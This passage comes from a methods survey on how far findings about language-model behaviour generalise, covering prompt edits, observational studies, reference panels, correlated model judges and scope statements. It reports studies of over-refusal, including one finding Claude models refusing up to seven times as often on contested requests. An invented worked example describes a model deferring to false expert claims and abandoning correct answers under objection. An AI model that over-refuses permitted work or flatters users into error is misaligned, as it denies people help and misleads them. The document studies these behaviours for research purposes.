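In one such setting, the prompt contains a hint. For example, a multiple-choice question might include the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model has to say whether removing the remark would change its answer. Both models became much better at this, although their training had not targeted hints. They also improved on new WildChat cases and on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour. There they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations.

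So the skill of predicting the effects of edits generalised, but the explanation of any one behaviour did not. The finding that parameter names mislead Gemma is still about one piece of code and the variants the investigator tried. The skill also doesn't seem to depend on a model having special insight into itself. When the researchers trained one model on data about another, it predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did.

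Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. On the hint questions, the larger model attributed its answers correctly 68% of the time, up from 59%, while the smaller one did not improve. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict what would happen but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

### Watching without intervening

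A researcher can also record what a model does without changing the prompts. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, looked for the values that models express in real interactions and arranged them in a hierarchy. The results don't depend on the wording of a questionnaire, and they can include values that a questionnaire's author would never have listed.

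Such a study can support a claim about how often a value appears in a particular service's conversations over a particular period, which no questionnaire can do. The rate may not hold for other services or periods because it depends on the mix of conversations, as the refusal rates of the pharmacy and the recipe site do.

Causes are harder to establish from recorded conversations. If a model expresses caution more often in medical conversations than in ones about programming, it might be responding to the topic, but people who ask about their health may also write more anxiously, mention their age, or ask for advice more often than for facts. One can compare anxious medical questions with calm ones if the record contains enough of each, but users who write calmly probably differ in other ways that nobody recorded. Rewriting an anxious question in a calm tone and sampling new responses would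 show whether tone matters for that question.

A random sample of conversations can also miss rare conditions. If a behaviour occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. It takes about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some conditions, such as an instruction that the company plans to add next month, may not occur in the record at all.

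Finally, someone has to decide which value each response expresses. If a language model does this, changing its instructions can change the count. In Park and colleagues' study, changing the judge's instructions changed how often it found omissions. Using real conversations avoids artificially worded questions, but the count can still depend on how the judge's instructions are worded.

### What each design can establish

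| | Reworded tests | Edited real prompts | Observed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Researchers | Users, then edited | Users |
| Can it show that a change in the prompt causes a change in behaviour? | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Can it estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use? | Only if the test resembles that use | Only with a random sample of prompts | Yes, for one service and period |
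| Can it cover rare conditions? | Yes, if someone thinks of them | Yes, if an edit creates them | Only with a very large sample |

A designed test is the right choice when the conditions of interest are rare or don't exist yet, but it may not resemble anything users do. Few people ask a chatbot to choose between ten American lives and one Japanese life, and a model giving advice about foreign aid wouldn't normally reply with a single letter. Röttger and colleagues found different opinions in essays than in multiple-choice answers, so we can't assume that results from an artificial test will hold in real conversations.

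Editing real prompts keeps much of their realism and still allows causal conclusions. However, the WildChat prompts come from ChatGPT users, and people who use a different model, for instance inside a company's own software, may ask for quite different things. An edit can also produce a prompt that no user would have written.

The designs work well together. A company could take a random sample of last month's conversations to estimate how often its model gives overcautious medical advice. It could then edit a few hundred of those prompts, changing the tone in some and the user's age in others, and sample several responses to each to measure how these changes affect the advice. It could reweight the effects to estimate them for a different mix of the same kinds of user, but it would need to write and test new prompts for other kinds.

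## Comparisons against a panel of models or judges

A company that finds overcautious advice in 5% of its model's medical conversations needs to compare the model with others to tell whether that is a lot. "Unusual", "distinctive" and "more cautious" all imply such a comparison, but people often use them without saying which models they mean. A reference panel is the fixed set of models, judges or other items that a researcher scores a model against.

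### One hedging rate, two verdicts

Suppose a model hedges in 30% of its answers to some set of prompts. One common way to express how unusual this is uses the standard deviation of the panel's rates:

score = (model's rate − panel's mean rate) / panel's standard deviation.

| Reference panel | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Score of the 30% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 points | +2 |
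| B | 40% | 10 points | −1 |

The model hedges a great deal compared with panel A and is rather direct compared with panel B, though its answers are the same in both comparisons. If panel A's rates had a larger standard deviation, of 20 points, the model's score of +2 against that panel would fall to +1, again with no change in its answers.

The raw rate of 30% depends on the prompts but not on any other model. The relative score depends on how both the model and the panel answer those prompts. On harder medical questions, the model and the average member of panel A might both hedge 60% of the time, which would make the model typical. Readers can use the raw rate to work out the score against a new panel, but they can't recover the 30% from a score of +2 alone.

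Comparisons between two models are safer. A second model that hedges in 20% of its answers scores +1 against panel A and −2 against panel B, below the first model both times. Changing the reference panel shifts and rescales this kind of score but keeps the models in the same order, though changing the wrapper can still reorder them.

### Twelve models on conflicting values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models on requests that force a choice between two values. They wanted to find gaps in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations, and had three models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other.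 In one request, for example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. After selecting for variety, they kept about 300,000 requests.

The panel had five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). A model then matched each response to a point on the scale. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the larger of the two values' results. A scenario counts as high-disagreement at 1.5 or above, and 43,960 scenarios met this threshold after near-duplicates were removed.

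This measure depends on how many models each company has in the panel. Suppose Grok 4 scores 6 on some value and the other eleven models all score 1. The standard deviation is about 1.4, so the scenario doesn't count. If the panel had one model from each of the four companies, the same answers would give a standard deviation above 2, and the scenario would count.

The count of outliers has a similar problem. A model is an outlier on a scenario if its score differs significantly from those of at least nine of the other eleven. Only seven of the twelve are not Claude models, so a Claude model can be an outlier only if it also differs from at least two of the other four Claude models. Grok 4 was an outlier most often, perhaps partly because it has no relatives in the panel. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro has no relatives there either, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked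 second.

In a summary of the same title on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Zhang and colleagues describe Claude models as consistently the most cautious, refusing potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models. That comparison covers only the high-disagreement scenarios, and leaving out scenarios where models agree can make the ratio much larger. Suppose one model refuses 140 of 200 high-disagreement scenarios and another refuses 20, a ratio of seven to one. If both also refuse 100 of the other 800 scenarios, the totals are 240 and 120, a ratio of two to one.

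The ranking also depends on what counts as caution. OpenAI's o3 refused outright most often, whereas Claude models usually explained why and offered alternatives. On biological topics, Claude 4 Opus refused far more than usual because of a separate safety classifier, so some of those refusals came from the product rather than the model. The most dangerous requests are underrepresented because the models writing the scenarios often refused to produce them. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge bias from drawing the values from conversations with Claude and from using mostly Claude models as judges.

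The choice of panel can also be useful, because disagreement among models trained on one specification seems to be a better guide to that specification's faults than disagreement across a wider panel. Zhang and colleagues used three models as judges to check the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges flagged all five models' responses as non-compliant or ambiguous in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, 3.6% of scenarios where the whole panel of twelve disagreed, and 5.1% of scenarios where the five OpenAI models disagreed among themselves.

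Some of the conclusions don't depend on a reference panel. For example, the researchers report a conflict between the specification's instruction to assume good intentions and its restrictions on risky information. They found it because models disagreed, but anyone can check it by reading the specification.

### How many opinions nine judges provide

The three judges of compliance often disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict on only 68 to 77% of the 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses, and the other two judges flagged about 36% each. Researchers often take a majority vote in such cases, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel out, but this works well only if the judges make different errors.

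Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. He recorded which pairs each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

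k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Survey statisticians use a formula for effective sample size that can be applied here by treating all the judges as one group. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. More judges with the same average correlation would add little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

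Nine effective votes is too high a baseline, because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed. The average correlation fell to 0.06, which corresponds to about six effective votes. Shared difficulty of this kind therefore explains the drop from nine to six, but the further drop to two needs another explanation, such as similar training.

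The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli estimated for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies didn't prevent shared errors. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two judges came from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar.

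Rewording the judges' prompt left the effective number at 2.17, and reversing the order of the answer options gave 2.15. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On two other sets of sentence pairs it was 2.35 and 2.48, and on a task of choosing the better of two responses it was 1.99. The effective number therefore stayed low across these prompts and tasks. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that a judge's instructions can greatly change what it reports, because the effective number measures how similar the judges' errors are, and that similarity can stay the same when a new prompt makes every judge stricter.

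The figure of 2.18 is also panel-relative. Its confidence interval, from 2.07 to 2.31, accounts for variation in the choice of sentence pairs but not of judges, and Kohli says another panel might produce a different figure. All his tasks also had a short list of permitted answers, and judges may differ more when assessing long pieces of writing.

Suppose nine judges agree that a model's answers to 50 prompts are evasive. If the judges share a habit of reading caveats as evasion, they may agree only because of it. Even nine independent and accurate judges would establish only that those 50 answers are evasive. Adding judges reduces grading error but provides no information about prompts the model hasn't answered, so it can't turn a panel-relative finding into a model-intrinsic claim.

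### When a new panel changes the winner

Changing the reference panel could not reverse the order of two models on the hedging scores, but it can on other relative scores. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) wanted to measure whether models can propose hypotheses that are both true and surprising. Their main experiments used NAS-Bench-201, a table of results for thousands of small image-recognition networks. A typical hypothesis is that changing one part of a network has a larger effect when another part has a certain setting, and the researchers can check this against the table.

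To measure surprise, they asked a panel of other models for the probability of every possible claim, then adjusted these probabilities to fit how often such claims are true. The score for a set of claims is

R = Σ(T − π),

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. A true claim that the panel put at 0.3 adds 0.7 to the score, while one it put at 0.9 adds only 0.1. A false claim at 0.3 subtracts 0.3.

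When Anthropic's Opus simply proposed ten claims at a time, it scored +5.15 per set against Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, and +1.03 against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The claims were the same in both comparisons, and 87% of them were true. Astra's probabilities predict the truth much better than Haiku's, so Astra gave fewer of Opus's true claims a low probability. The score would be zero against a panel that predicted every answer correctly with certainty.

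Yang and Shi then tested ways of improving on simply asking for ten claims. In one, Sonnet, another Anthropic model, drafted 30 claims and chose ten in a separate step. In another, Astra read the results of about 100 experiments before proposing anything. The table shows how much each method changed R, depending on which model supplied the probabilities:

| Model supplying the probabilities | Sonnet drafts 30 and keeps 10 | Astra reads experiments first |
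|---|---|---|
| Haiku | +1.26 | −0.56 |
| Sonnet | +1.25 | −0.12 |
| Opus | +1.51 | +1.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1.82 | +2.69 |

The drafting method helps no matter which model supplies the probabilities. Reading experiments seems to hurt when Haiku supplies them and to help when Opus does. The share of Astra's claims that were true fell from 69% to 50% when it read the experiments, a drop that doesn't depend on the panel. Unlike the hedging score, R weights each claim separately, and those weights change with the panel, so the method that does better under one panel can do worse under another.

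Yang and Shi ran these panel comparisons after seeing their main results, and they treat the pattern for experiments as a hypothesis. They suggest that learning from evidence may register as surprise only against a panel that knows at least as much as the model being scored. But nearly all their well-informed panels included Opus or Astra, so they could not separate the effect of a panel's knowledge from the effect of including a particular strong model.

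The drafting result has better support, because it also held in preregistered tests with the main panel of Haiku and Opus. It held under eight panels, which covered all combinations of the other three models and Sonnet's own ratings. These panels overlap heavily, so they are far from eight independent confirmations. The gain also depends on a few claims that Sonnet proposed repeatedly. When Yang and Shi accounted for this repetition, the gain was no longer significant against Sonnet's own ratings.

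### From these models to other models

A finding that one model is the most cautious of twelve is enough for a company choosing among those twelve. Calling the model "unusually cautious for a language model" treats the twelve as a sample from some larger population, although nobody sampled them from one. Trott points out that available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so they do not represent the models that people could build.

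For claims about mechanisms, one must also decide what it would mean for two models to have the same one. Trott proposes five ways in which components of different models may correspond:

- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at the same point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, for instance, helps a model continue a repeated sequence and works together with a previous-token head.
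- Configuration: they occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activations.

He regards shared function as the minimum requirement, because components that do different jobs are different mechanisms wherever they are. The other four can vary independently. For example, two heads in different models might do the same job but form at different stages of training, and a researcher could then ask what else differs between the models.

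His experiment on previous-token heads tested development and position. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, let A(i, j) be the share of attention that h gives to token j when processing token i. The head's score is its average attention to the preceding token:

[A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1).

Trott calculated this at 16 points in the training of each of his 36 Pythia models. Models of the same size differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training, such as the initial weights. He took the score of the highest-scoring head in each model at each point, which gave one curve per model. The average correlation was 0.99 between curves for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between curves for different sizes. Any two curves that stay low and then rise will correlate fairly well, so the shared start of the rise, at roughly 1,000 training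 steps, is better evidence of consistent timing. The rise was slightly earlier and steeper in larger models, and reached a higher peak.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest models (14 million parameters), they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary and need not match across seeds, but a layer's place in the network matters to the computation.

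Trott notes that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the heads correspond in how they develop, but it doesn't establish that they correspond in function. The models also share their training data and basic design. Like the verdicts of judges who make the same mistakes, their results may agree because of what the models have in common, so 36 of them provide less evidence about language models in general than 36 unrelated models would. Trott chose this narrow population because he reasoned that findings that don't generalise here are unlikely to generalise anywhere.

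### More models or more prompts

Whether a finding replicates in other models is a separate question from whether it generalizes across prompts within one model. Suppose ten models each refuse 80% of a set of formally worded medical questions, but only 20% of the same questions in casual language. The 80% rate replicates in all ten models but doesn't hold for casual wording. Conversely, a model might refuse half the prompts of every kind tested while its closest relative refuses a tenth, so its refusal rate generalizes across prompts but doesn't replicate in the other model.

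In each of the three models that Rai and colleagues studied, a circuit found on prompts with names worked less well on prompts with letter labels, so this limit on the circuits' scope replicated across the models. By contrast, Minder and colleagues found a trace of fine-tuning that held across texts but not across training methods.

To answer both questions, a researcher has to vary models and prompts together. Trott did this on a small scale when he checked, across all nine of the smallest models, that the heads behaved alike from story to story. To extend the result beyond English stories, he would need to run the same models on other kinds of text rather than run a tenth model on the same stories.

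## How to report scope, and what each wider claim requires

Trott's result on previous-token heads covers 36 models but only ten English stories, and a reader who knows only one of those numbers will misjudge how far it extends. A scope statement, which can be a paragraph or a small table, gives both numbers and whatever else determines what a result covers. Most of it is quick to write because the researcher already has the information.

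### What a scope statement contains

Several researchers have proposed parts of such a statement. "Synthesis" in the last column marks an item that follows from how results have changed with the panel rather than from any of their proposals.

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, randomness setting, system prompt and any filters | Noël for the version; otherwise synthesis |
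| Prompts | Who wrote them, the rule for selecting them, how many the researcher dropped and why | Synthesis |
| Population | The wider set of inputs the panel stands for, or "none" | Joshi and colleagues |
| Reference panel | The comparison models or judges, and the reason for choosing them | Synthesis |
| Measure | The exact quantity, and the prompts over which it is an average | Joshi and colleagues |
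| Analysis choices | Thresholds, tie-breaking, layers, text formatting | Noël; Sheng and Fu |
| Results by group | A figure for each group of prompts as well as the average | Noël for wrappers; otherwise synthesis |
| Controls | The score of a meaningless direction, a random circuit or a neutral prompt | Noël; Sheng and Fu |
| Limits | Conditions where the result failed, and conditions nobody tested | Joshi and colleagues; Sheng and Fu |

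Dropped prompts are easy to leave out of a paper and can change a result substantially. Suppose a researcher writes 200 prompts, drops 140 on which the model did nothing unusual, and finds some behaviour on 45 of the remaining 60. The reported rate of 75% is accurate for those 60, but the rate across all 200 is 22.5%.

Conclusions can depend on the choice of measure. Trott replaced average attention to the preceding token with other measures, such as the ratio of that attention to a head's attention to the current token. His conclusions about where the heads form changed, but his conclusions about when they form stayed the same.

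Small analysis choices matter for the same reason. To reproduce four published scores, Noël had to match three conventions missing from the original description. Three of the scores then agreed to within 0.002. He also found that two released data files have layers and items swapped relative to the others, and the sign of a published relationship with model size depends on which arrangement is right. Sheng and Fu set a limit on the loss they would accept after removing components. Raising that limit from 0.04 to 0.08 changed the ranking of training histories by circuit size.

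### What the published proposals add

The oldest and simplest proposal, made by Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2021, is to test every interpretation on several datasets. In their word counts, the share of neuron-word pairs with a steady trend fell from an average of 27% in one dataset to 9% across two, 3.8% across three and 1.9% across all four. About half of the trends that held in three datasets failed in the fourth, and a fifth dataset might well have eliminated more.

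Noël adds that authors should publish the score for every wrapper they build. An average would hide the variation that matters most, and publishing every score also lets readers see which wrappers gave dull results. He also asks for the score of a meaningless direction, with its spread, so that readers can see whether the real score stands out.

His estimates of how many wrappers are needed to compare models vary widely. The differences he measured between the Qwen2.5 models are so small that adding wrappers without also adding items would never bring the generalizability coefficient to 0.80. If the models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine wrappers would be enough, and his figures for the OLMo-2 models give ten. A stricter analysis, which treats the announcement of a test and the description of ordinary use as separate facets, requires 56 announcements. A researcher therefore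 has to estimate the variances before choosing the number of wrappers.

Noël also tested and withdrew his own idea that leaving out the first and last layers would make comparisons between models more reliable. In a preregistered test on new wrappers, the confidence interval for the change in the coefficient ran from −0.283 to +0.244, so leaving them out might help or do harm. None of the other proposals comes with such a test, and it would be useful to know whether papers that follow them hold up better.

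For circuits, Sheng and Fu also specify the object being compared and the rule for comparing it. "These models share a circuit" is unclear until readers know whether the circuit is a compact set of components or a wider graph, what the researchers compared, and how much overlap to expect by chance. A table in their paper shows what each piece of evidence covers. For example, the accuracy results come from three training runs at each of five sparsity levels, while the causal result, from experiments that disabled the extra components for multi-step proofs, has a narrower base of four models from a single seed.

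Joshi and colleagues add the estimand, the intervention class and the equivalence class, and offer a seven-line checklist. Its last line begins "This applies to: (and not beyond)", and their example answer limits a finding to GPT-2 small and English subject-verb agreement, excluding other languages, larger models and other tasks. The checklist also has a line for what an author varied as a check, such as prompt templates or random seeds. Noël asks for a separate result for each of these, but Joshi and colleagues do not.

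In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Many circuit experiments, for example, assume that the edit does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. If a backup takes over whenever the researcher disables the main circuit, the experiment will understate the main circuit's importance.

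### How often papers meet these standards

Lin and Liu read ten well-known interpretability papers in full. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None tested whether its assumptions could be false, though three included a partial check. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as causal support, without saying what else would have to be true.

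Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them all, so these counts do not estimate how common the omissions are. They also had two people code 30 papers, and report that none of these had a dedicated section either. But those coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section could appear. The two coders agreed on how to code the disclosure of assumptions for just 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu interpret this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, though unclear coding rules would also lower agreement.

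The audit by Joshi and colleagues, which judged that about half of 186 claims could be read as too strong, needs similar care. Language models did the annotation, with some human checking. The main figure was 53.5%, with a confidence interval from 44% to 63%. It fell to 47% when the researchers excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and to 42% when they reran the main annotating model with a fixed prompt. The audit also counts "encodes" as one of the strongest causal claims, but the checklist in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association only, so an author who followed the checklist could fail the audit.

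Limited space does not seem to explain the strong wording, since the rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere. The rate was higher in papers on circuit discovery (64% across 16 papers) than in applied work (35% across 7 papers), but both samples are small.

Neither audit counted how often authors name their panel when they state a result. Such a count would be fairly easy to do, and without it nobody can say how common the omission is.

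### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table takes the five scopes in turn, using a refusal rate of about half as the example.

| Scope | Permitted wording | Minimum evidence | Result that would defeat it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This panel | "The model refused 50 of these 100 prompts" | A full record of prompts, settings and responses | A recount with a different total | Definition of a panel-relative finding |
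| The distribution behind it | "The model refuses 50% of prompts from this source, give or take 10 points" | A random sample from a named source, with an interval that allows for related prompts | A second random sample with a clearly different rate | Sampling theory |
| A stated class of distributions | "The rate is between 40% and 60% on panels of this kind" | Several independently written panels, each with its whole confidence interval inside the range | One such panel clearly outside the range | Bolukbasi and colleagues and Noël for varied texts; the range is synthesis |
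| The whole model | "The rate is between 40% and 60% across the languages, subjects and settings the model supports" | Panels drawn at random from that whole range, and a search for counterexamples | A panel or setting in that range clearly outside 40 to 60% | Synthesis |
| Other models | "Models A to F each refuse about half of these prompts" | The same panels run on every model named | A named model with a clearly different rate | Trott for naming the models; otherwise synthesis |

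These rules apply to claims about rates and tendencies, not to claims that a model can do something. A claim about what causes a behaviour also requires an intervention, whatever its scope.

Trott's example sentences in the last row all end with a list of the models, as in "emerged after 2B tokens were observed across model instances". A researcher could replace the list with "models of this family" only after selecting models from the family by a stated rule. The sentence also needs to state which prompts the finding covers.

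For the claims in the third and fourth rows, a researcher has to decide how many panels to test. Suppose the researcher lists every kind of panel in the class, draws m of them at random, and finds that all m fall within the range. The researcher can then be 95% confident that at least a share 0.05^(1/m) of the class would fall within it. That share is 74% for ten panels and 86% for 20, and reaching 95% takes 59 panels. Unless the researcher tests the whole class, "every panel" is an extrapolation, and "at least 95% of panels" is more accurate.

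### When a cluster is said to belong to the whole model

A cluster needs more evidence than a rate, because the groups themselves may come from the panel. None of the published proposals covers this case. The following requirements are a synthesis of the definition of a model-intrinsic claim and the tests for behavioural clusters:

1. The researcher states the class of inputs before testing, including subjects, languages, lengths of conversation and system prompts. "Ordinary use" is too vague, because any failure could later count as unusual.
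2. At least two panels come from people who have not seen the original prompts. The researcher sorts the new responses with the boundary from the first panel, since clustering them afresh could produce different groups with the same names.
3. The cluster passes the same tests on the new panels as on the first, from the comparison with structureless data to the prediction of other behaviour.
4. Someone with a reason to succeed looks for inputs in the class on which the pattern disappears. The report gives the time spent and every counterexample found, because an hour's fruitless search means very little.
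5. The researcher sets a tolerance in advance and says what it applies to. The share of responses in a cluster may vary with the subject while the cluster remains real. In that case the tolerance could apply to a difference, for example that members give way to objections at least 20 points more often than other responses do.

### Rewriting "the model has a deferential persona"

Suppose a paper concludes that "the model has a deferential persona". The model, the study and all its figures are invented. A full panel-relative report might read:

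> Model M (version of 14 May 2026, temperature 1, no system prompt) answered 120 English prompts five times each. In every prompt, a user who claims to be an expert says something false and asks for advice based on it. One author wrote 150 prompts, 50 each on medicine, law and arithmetic, and dropped ten from each subject because the false statement was ambiguous. The prompts do not represent any wider population. A judge model rated each response for agreement, apology and praise. K-means with two groups placed 348 of the 600 responses (58%) in a group with high ratings on all three, which we call deferential. The share was 82% for medicine (95% confidence interval 73 to 91%), 74% for law (63 to 85%) and 18% for arithmetic (9 to 27%). The intervals allow for similarity between responses to the same prompt. When the user asked the same questions without making a claim, 6% of responses fell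 in the deferential group. The silhouette score was 0.58, compared with 0.31 for artificial data with the same spread and no groups. Four other models, chosen because they were free to use, had deferential shares of 35 to 61% on these prompts. We did not test other languages, longer conversations or system prompts.

An abstract can report this in one sentence: "On 120 prompts written for this study, Model M usually deferred to self-described experts who made false claims about medicine or law, but rarely to those who made false claims about arithmetic." This is longer than the original claim, but a hospital and an accountant should draw different conclusions from it. It omits "persona" because the study found only three features that occur together in one kind of response, which is much less than a character. "Unusually deferential" would also be wrong, since at least one of the other models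 deferred more often.

The first additional result comes from two outside teams, who each write 200 new prompts per subject. With the original boundary between the groups, the deferential shares are 77% and 83% for medicine, 72% and 80% for law, and 15% and 41% for arithmetic. The claim no longer depends on one author's phrasing, so it can be widened to "Model M usually defers when a self-described expert makes a false medical or legal claim in English, with rates of 72 to 83% on three independently written panels." The arithmetic figures vary too much to combine and should be reported separately for each panel.

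The second result concerns a different behaviour. In new conversations on the same medical and legal questions, the model first answers correctly and the user then objects without giving a reason. The model abandons its answer in 74% of conversations on questions where it had mostly been deferential before, and in 45% on the others. Both figures come from the same two subjects, so the contrast with arithmetic cannot explain the difference. This result supports the wider claim of "a pattern of deference that extends to unsupported objections". The claim must still name the two subjects, because the result adds a behaviour but no new subjects.

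For the third result, the researchers list 40 non-mathematical subjects in five languages, giving 200 combinations, and set in advance a range of 65 to 90% for the deferential share. Outside writers produce a panel of 200 prompts for each of 60 randomly drawn combinations. In 58 of the 60, the whole confidence interval for the share lies inside the range, which gives 95% confidence that at least about nine in ten of the 200 combinations meet the standard. The two that fail both concern computer programming. Three people also spend two days looking for counterexamples, and find that a system prompt telling the model to check users' claims cuts the share to 12%.

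The claim may now read: "Without a system prompt, Model M usually defers to self-described experts who make false claims on non-mathematical subjects in five languages. Programming is a partial exception, and an instruction to check claims largely removes the effect." If the researchers removed programming from the class to report a perfect record, they would be drawing the boundary to fit the results, and the revised claim would need new panels.

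The evidence still doesn't support the original sentence. A persona would presumably also appear when the user says nothing false, or when the model is writing a story or using software. None of the three results covers those cases. The word "persona" also suggests a common cause inside the model, which nobody has looked for.

### Cost, caveats and untested inputs

Running this many panels often takes little computing in studies of activations. Noël's main results covered ten models and took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Those models were small, however, and his method did not require them to generate text.

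Behavioural studies take more work, mostly in writing the prompts. Joshi and colleagues paid about $139 for language models to process some 45 million tokens in their audit, or roughly $3 per million. The third result about Model M involves 60,000 responses. If a judge reads 1,000 tokens for each, the grading would cost under $200 at that average price, or about five times as much with the most expensive model in the audit. Writing the 12,000 prompts at five minutes each would take a thousand hours. Using 40 prompts per panel would cut this to 200 hours, but the confidence intervals would be more than twice as wide, so the researchers would have to accept a looser tolerance. A researcher without the time or money for this can still publish the first report, which needs only one panel.

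Readers can miss a useful finding among the caveats when authors put a bold claim in the abstract and a page of limitations at the end. Authors can avoid this by putting the one or two most important conditions in the claim itself and the rest in a table. Joshi and colleagues cite well-judged wording from other papers, including "probes fail to generalise" and "SAEs struggle to reach baseline" (SAEs are sparse autoencoders). Both phrases are short and blunt, and they need no hedging because they describe what happened in the experiment. The researchers add that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploratory work or make publication harder.

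Nobody can test every input, but some classes of input are small enough to test completely. For example, there are only 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in one fixed wording. For larger classes, random sampling supports a claim about most panels, and an explanation of why a result should hold can justify some confidence beyond those panels. Minder and colleagues had such an explanation for traces of narrow fine-tuning, and they tested it by making the training more varied. Neither approach gives much assurance against people who search for a rare prompt that makes the result fail. A claim that a model never does something under attack should therefore be limited to the attacks tried.

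### Exploratory studies and decisions about deployment

An exploratory case study can reasonably limit its claims to its own panel. Its purpose is often to find something worth testing, and 120 prompts by one author are enough for that. It still needs a scope statement so the next researcher knows what to vary, but it doesn't need 60 panels. Joshi and colleagues similarly accept that a method that works without a guarantee may be good enough for exploration, but argue that safety-critical deployment requires asking why it works and when it will stop working.

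A study used to justify deployment has to cover the inputs and settings of that deployment. Suppose a company wants to use Model M on a legal helpline. It should test the model with the helpline's system prompt, on a random sample of real questions, and set the tolerance according to the harm a wrong answer could do. It should also have people try to make the model fail, and repeat the tests whenever the model version or system prompt changes.

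The evidence required also depends on the decision. The first report's 74% for law comes from only 40 prompts, but it is enough to delay the helpline, because delay requires only a credible risk and the result shows a serious problem on questions that callers might ask. A rate of 2% on the same prompts would not be enough to launch it, because a launch relies on the model behaving well on questions that nobody has tried.
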